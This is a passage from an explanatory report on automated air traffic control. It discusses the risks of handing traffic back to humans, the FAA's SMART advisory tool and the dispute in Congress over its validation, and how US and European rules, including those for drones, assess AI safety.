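A human controller probably could not take over from the automation at this level of traffic. If an instruction and the pilot's reply take ten seconds, speaking once to each of 62 aircraft takes more than ten minutes. Without intervention, the NASA traffic would have produced a loss of separation about every four minutes in an average sector. Since conflicts grow roughly with the square of the traffic, a sector at its peak of 62 aircraft could have had one about every half minute. The controller would also have to find each conflict after a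 period in which the automation had been looking for them.

If a human controller is the backup for a complete failure of the automation, the safe traffic limit is what that person can handle without it. In these sectors, that would be about 18 aircraft, which would sacrifice most of the extra capacity. NASA's design avoids this limit by using a second automated system as the backup, but that system helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first.

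Partial failures are also difficult. Keane and colleagues suggest that a program could give up control in conditions where the twin's predictions are unreliable. Mallard's designers would return control to people when storms force aircraft off the fixed routes. But storms raised controllers' workload in the NASA trial, so the program would hand over the traffic when people were already busier than usual. Mallard's emergency move could also fail in heavy traffic. If 62 aircraft shared the 13 levels between FL 290 and FL 410, there would be nearly five on each, and the program might not find an empty one.

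A better approach is to hand over early enough to reduce the traffic before it becomes unsafe. Suppose 62 aircraft are spread evenly along routes that take 20 minutes to cross a sector. If no more enter, the number falls to 18 after about 14 minutes. A plan that passes Mallard's 15-minute check would keep them separated for that long without any instructions, provided the simulator's predictions held. Neighbouring sectors would have to accept the departing aircraft, some of them at the wrong levels, while holding back or diverting traffic due to enter. They could not do this safely if the same fault had stopped their automation too.

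## What is in use in 2026, and on what evidence?

The programs that Project Bluebird examined have controlled only simulated traffic. The AI tool that American air traffic control adopted in 2026, the FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), works at a much earlier stage. It forecasts where airline traffic will become congested and suggests changes to schedules and routes. The FAA has announced savings of time and fuel, but has not announced any change in collision risk.

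### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers available. Ryan reports that the system looks for congestion hours or days ahead, early enough for planners to change a departure time or route before takeoff.

A presentation of the tool used Reagan National Airport in Washington as an example. Hourly demand there was within the airport's limits, but demand by the quarter hour had about a dozen peaks well above them. Suppose the limit is 30 flights an hour, an average of 7.5 per quarter hour, and airlines have scheduled 14, 6, 5 and 5 in successive quarter hours. The hourly total is within the limit, but almost half of the flights come in the first 15 minutes. A planner who notices this days ahead can move some flights earlier and others later, but on the day itself can only delay them.

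FAA specialists in Washington study the software's output and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The command centre passes the recommendations to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

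The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for traffic around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres, the facilities that control most high-altitude traffic in the United States. Air Space Intelligence supplies the system under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. According to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the company had previously done the much smaller job of making software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

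### The published results

In its November announcement, the FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons in total. SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day, in an area whose airports handle well over a thousand flights daily.

An average over the rerouted flights leaves out any delay to other flights. If 180 flights saved 10 minutes each by taking a less crowded route, flights already on that route may have lost some time. Traffic managers and airline dispatchers also rerouted flights before SMART existed, so they would probably have found some of these routes without it. A better test would compare all flights on similar days with and without the tool, or use SMART only on randomly chosen days.

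The results provide almost no information about collision risk. If each of the 180 flights lasted two hours and none had a collision, the true rate could still be one collision every 120 flight hours. Even with a much larger sample, assessing the risk would require a measure more closely related to safety, such as how often a sector exceeded its traffic limit or the number of losses of separation per flight hour.

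### How advice about flow changes collision risk

SMART belongs to the first of ICAO's three layers of defence, strategic conflict management. A bad recommendation leads to a collision only if the later layers also fail, but it can leave more conflicts for those layers to resolve.

For example, suppose that two sectors of equal size have 14 and 6 aircraft. The first has 91 pairs that could come into conflict and the second has 15, for a total of 106. If planners reroute four aircraft so that each sector has ten, the total falls to 90. On the simple gas model, that means 15% fewer conflicts with the same traffic. Spreading traffic peaks over time has the same effect. It could be especially valuable around Washington, where investigators of the 2025 collision found that airlines had bunched their flights around the hour.

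The same kind of advice can also make matters worse. Suppose both sectors start with 10 aircraft and a storm is approaching the first. SMART recommends moving four flights to the second, which would then have 14. If the storm also forces four other flights to divert there, the second sector has 18 aircraft and 153 pairs. Without SMART's recommendation, it would have 14 aircraft and 91 pairs. Eighteen was the usual limit for the sectors in NASA's 2010 trial, so one more unexpected arrival would put the sector over that limit.

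A reroute might save 10 minutes and keep every sector within its limit on aircraft numbers, but still add conflicts if it crosses a busy stream or requires a climb through levels where traffic flies in other directions. Software that scores routes on delay and fuel alone would not account for those conflicts.

Central planning also makes forecasting errors more alike. When each centre and airline makes its own forecast, some will be too high and others too low, but a mistake about a storm in one shared forecast could send traffic from several centres towards the same gap in the weather. Reviewers may miss the mistake if they all rely on that forecast. Local managers are best placed to notice it because they know their own sectors, but they need enough time and training to disagree with a recommendation.

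The FAA could study these effects safely by replaying recorded traffic from past days in a fast-time simulator, with and without SMART's recommendations, and counting the conflicts and crowded sectors in each case. The comparison would show whether the tool relieved controllers or moved their problems elsewhere, though it would not give a collision rate.

### The dispute over validation

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART in the Washington area. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reports that they wanted to see SMART's safety evaluations, including how it would perform in severe weather or equipment outages. They also asked who would be accountable if a recommendation contributed to an accident. In their letter, they asked whether the FAA had completed and signed the formal risk assessment used in its own safety management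 system, and how it would record staff overrides of the software.

Four days later, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the tool. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, quote the Democrats' complaint that frontline safety staff had "little to no input" into its development. The controllers' union told NPR that it had not helped design, test or introduce SMART, so it could not judge the tool's effect on controllers. The main airline trade group praised the tool's potential to improve safety and capacity.

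The FAA expanded use of the tool before publicly answering these questions. The lawmakers understood that the Washington launch would begin a 90-day evaluation ending on 20 December, but the FAA announced national use after 50 days. An agency can reasonably end a trial early if the results are clear, but the figures for 180 flights don't show that the tool was ready for very different traffic and weather elsewhere.

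On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, saying they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they asked the FAA to provide its validation data and outage plans by 30 November. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. As of early December, no reply, completed audit or safety assessment appears to have become public.

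The agency's main defence is that SMART only gives advice. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had been sceptical, was less worried after speaking to the head of the FAA. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that the tool would not replace people, but doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

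The defence is sound for direct control, because an error in SMART can't send an aircraft to the wrong flight level unless several people and a pilot act on it. But the lawmakers' questions about training and overrides concern those people. Their October letter cited research showing that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when overworked. Human review is a strong safeguard only if reviewers sometimes reject advice for good reasons, so it would be useful to know what share of recommendations they reject and why.

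#### The November ground stop

On 13 November, three days after announcing the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours because of a communications failure. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that officials blamed ageing equipment. The FAA also said SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Air Space Intelligence denied that any of its products had caused the failure.

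The timing alone is weak evidence against the tool, because the FAA's communications were failing before the expansion. On the day SMART launched in Washington, a circuit failed at a control facility in Philadelphia, delaying flights across the Northeast. A construction crew had accidentally cut the backup line.

Ruling out SMART as the cause leaves open the lawmakers' question about what would happen if SMART itself failed. At first, a failure may have little effect, because traffic managers can return to their older tools. The danger would grow if the FAA came to accept schedules that were manageable only with SMART's forecasts. An outage could then leave managers with more traffic than they would have planned for without SMART. Traffic limits should therefore depend on what the backup can handle, as they should for an automated controller.

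### What US rules require

A 2025 White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, already covers AI of this kind. It lists traffic control systems among the uses it presumes to be "high-impact". An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. If the agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, it must record its reasons.

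The October letter asked what the Transportation Department had decided about SMART. The memorandum's definition depends on whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's safety. The department could argue that several people review SMART's advice and that controllers separate the aircraft. Critics could reply that a manager who usually accepts the advice is relying on it in practice. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would help settle this too.

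For AI used closer to the task of separating aircraft, the FAA published a safety assurance roadmap in 2024. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because the latter may no longer behave as they did when tested a month earlier. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so it does not set a pass mark for a learned controller or a limit on collision risk.

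### What European rules require

In Europe, an air traffic service provider has to make a safety case whenever it changes the people, procedures or equipment it relies on. Under Regulation 2017/373, the provider chooses verifiable safety criteria, expressed either as a quantity of risk or as another measure related to risk. Meeting them should normally leave the service at least as safe as before. The provider may argue for a permanent reduction in safety if the change's other benefits justify it, so the law leaves some room to trade safety for throughput.

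This relative test avoids the need to agree on an acceptable collision rate, but the provider still has to know how safe the present service is. The provider also has to choose between a rate per flight hour and a rate per year, since more traffic can raise the yearly rate without changing the rate per flight hour.

#### Evidence about machine learning

Engineers usually check safety-related software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. That doesn't work well for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no line of code implements a requirement such as "detect every conflict within two minutes". In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published guidance on machine learning that adds checks on the data and the training.

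Developers of a program that predicts how quickly an airliner will climb, for example, would first define the conditions in which it may operate, such as aircraft types, altitudes and weather. They would then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the program on flights kept out of training, and check that the version installed in the control centre behaves like the one they tested. In service, the system would have to detect when conditions fell outside those limits. Controllers would also need enough explanation to judge when to trust its predictions.

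The guidance sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI teams up with a person, and level 3 AI has much more independence. A tool like SMART would be at level 1. The 2024 guidance stops at level 2 and covers programs that learn from a fixed set of data. It leaves reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the learned separation policies tested on air taxis and drones, for later work. A fully automatic separation system trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside the 2024 guidance because of both its independence and its training method.

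In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its approach into formal specifications and opened a public consultation that ran until February 2026. Such specifications make developers' evidence easier to compare, but good evidence about learning does not establish that the collision rate is low.

For example, suppose that each aircraft has one conflict per flight hour, which a learned program has to resolve. If the program resolves a million independent test conflicts without a failure, its true failure rate is below three in a million with 95% confidence. Assume, as in the earlier illustrations, that one failure in 60 becomes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and one NMAC in ten becomes a collision. The upper bound on the risk is then 5×10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents, which is twice ICAO's limit for one dimension. The bound is this close to the limit only because of the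 two assumed ratios. They describe aircraft that pass one another at random, but a faulty program could steer two aircraft towards the same point.

### Rules for drone traffic services

Regulators have gone further with automation for drones, but mainly before take-off. The European Union's Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in airspace that member states designate as "U-space". Drone operators there must use certified companies for four services: identifying drones in flight, providing airspace restrictions, reporting nearby traffic, and authorising flights. Flight authorisation includes checking that a planned flight does not overlap in space and time with one already approved.

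In U-space, flight authorisation is strategic deconfliction, which means resolving conflicts between planned flights before take-off. After take-off, the drone's operator receives traffic information and must act on it. The required services do not include a computer that issues avoiding instructions as a controller would. EU member states must assess the risks of each U-space airspace and set its performance requirements, so the evidence can differ between a harbour and a city centre.

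In the United States, the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas in July 2024 without people on the ground watching for other aircraft. Their planning services exchange information about intended flights and keep those flights from overlapping. Under ASTM F3548, an industry standard for such services, a drone should stay within its planned volume for at least 95% of the flight, so it could spend one minute of a 20-minute delivery outside that volume. The added risk depends on whether another drone is nearby at the time, which the percentage doesn't measure.

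The FAA's proposed rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight was still under review in early December 2026. Under the proposal, companies that provide this kind of planning would show compliance through methods the FAA accepts, including industry standards. The rule will not supply the missing middle layer unless the final version goes beyond the proposal.

### Is there a numerical target?

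The rules and guidance differ in what they count as evidence, and none of them sets a collision rate specifically for automated separation.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Main evidence | Limit on collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued 2025 | Testing, impact assessment, operator training | None |
| FAA roadmap on AI assurance | Published 2024 | Methods still to be developed | None |
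| EU Regulation 2017/373 | In force | Safety case for each change | Provider sets criteria, normally no less safe than before |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Published 2024; specifications proposed 2025 | Data, training, tests and monitoring | None |
| EU Regulation 2021/664 (drones) | Applied since 2023 | Certified services and a local risk assessment | No common figure |
| US rule on drone flights beyond sight | Under final review in December 2026 | Certified planning services | Proposal relies on accepted methods of compliance |

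Numerical safety limits do exist for related problems. ICAO's target of 5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour applies to separation standards for airliners, and a regulator could use it for an automated system too. European guidance for riskier drone operations limits the risk ratio of the equipment or procedures that a drone operator uses to avoid other aircraft. The ratio must be no more than 0.66 where encounters are rare, 0.33 where they are more common and 0.1 in the busiest airspace.

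These ratios give designers a clear test, but they don't account for how often encounters happen, so heavier traffic could raise the NMAC rate even if the equipment still passes the test. To prevent this, an authority would have to move the airspace into a stricter class or limit the number of flights.
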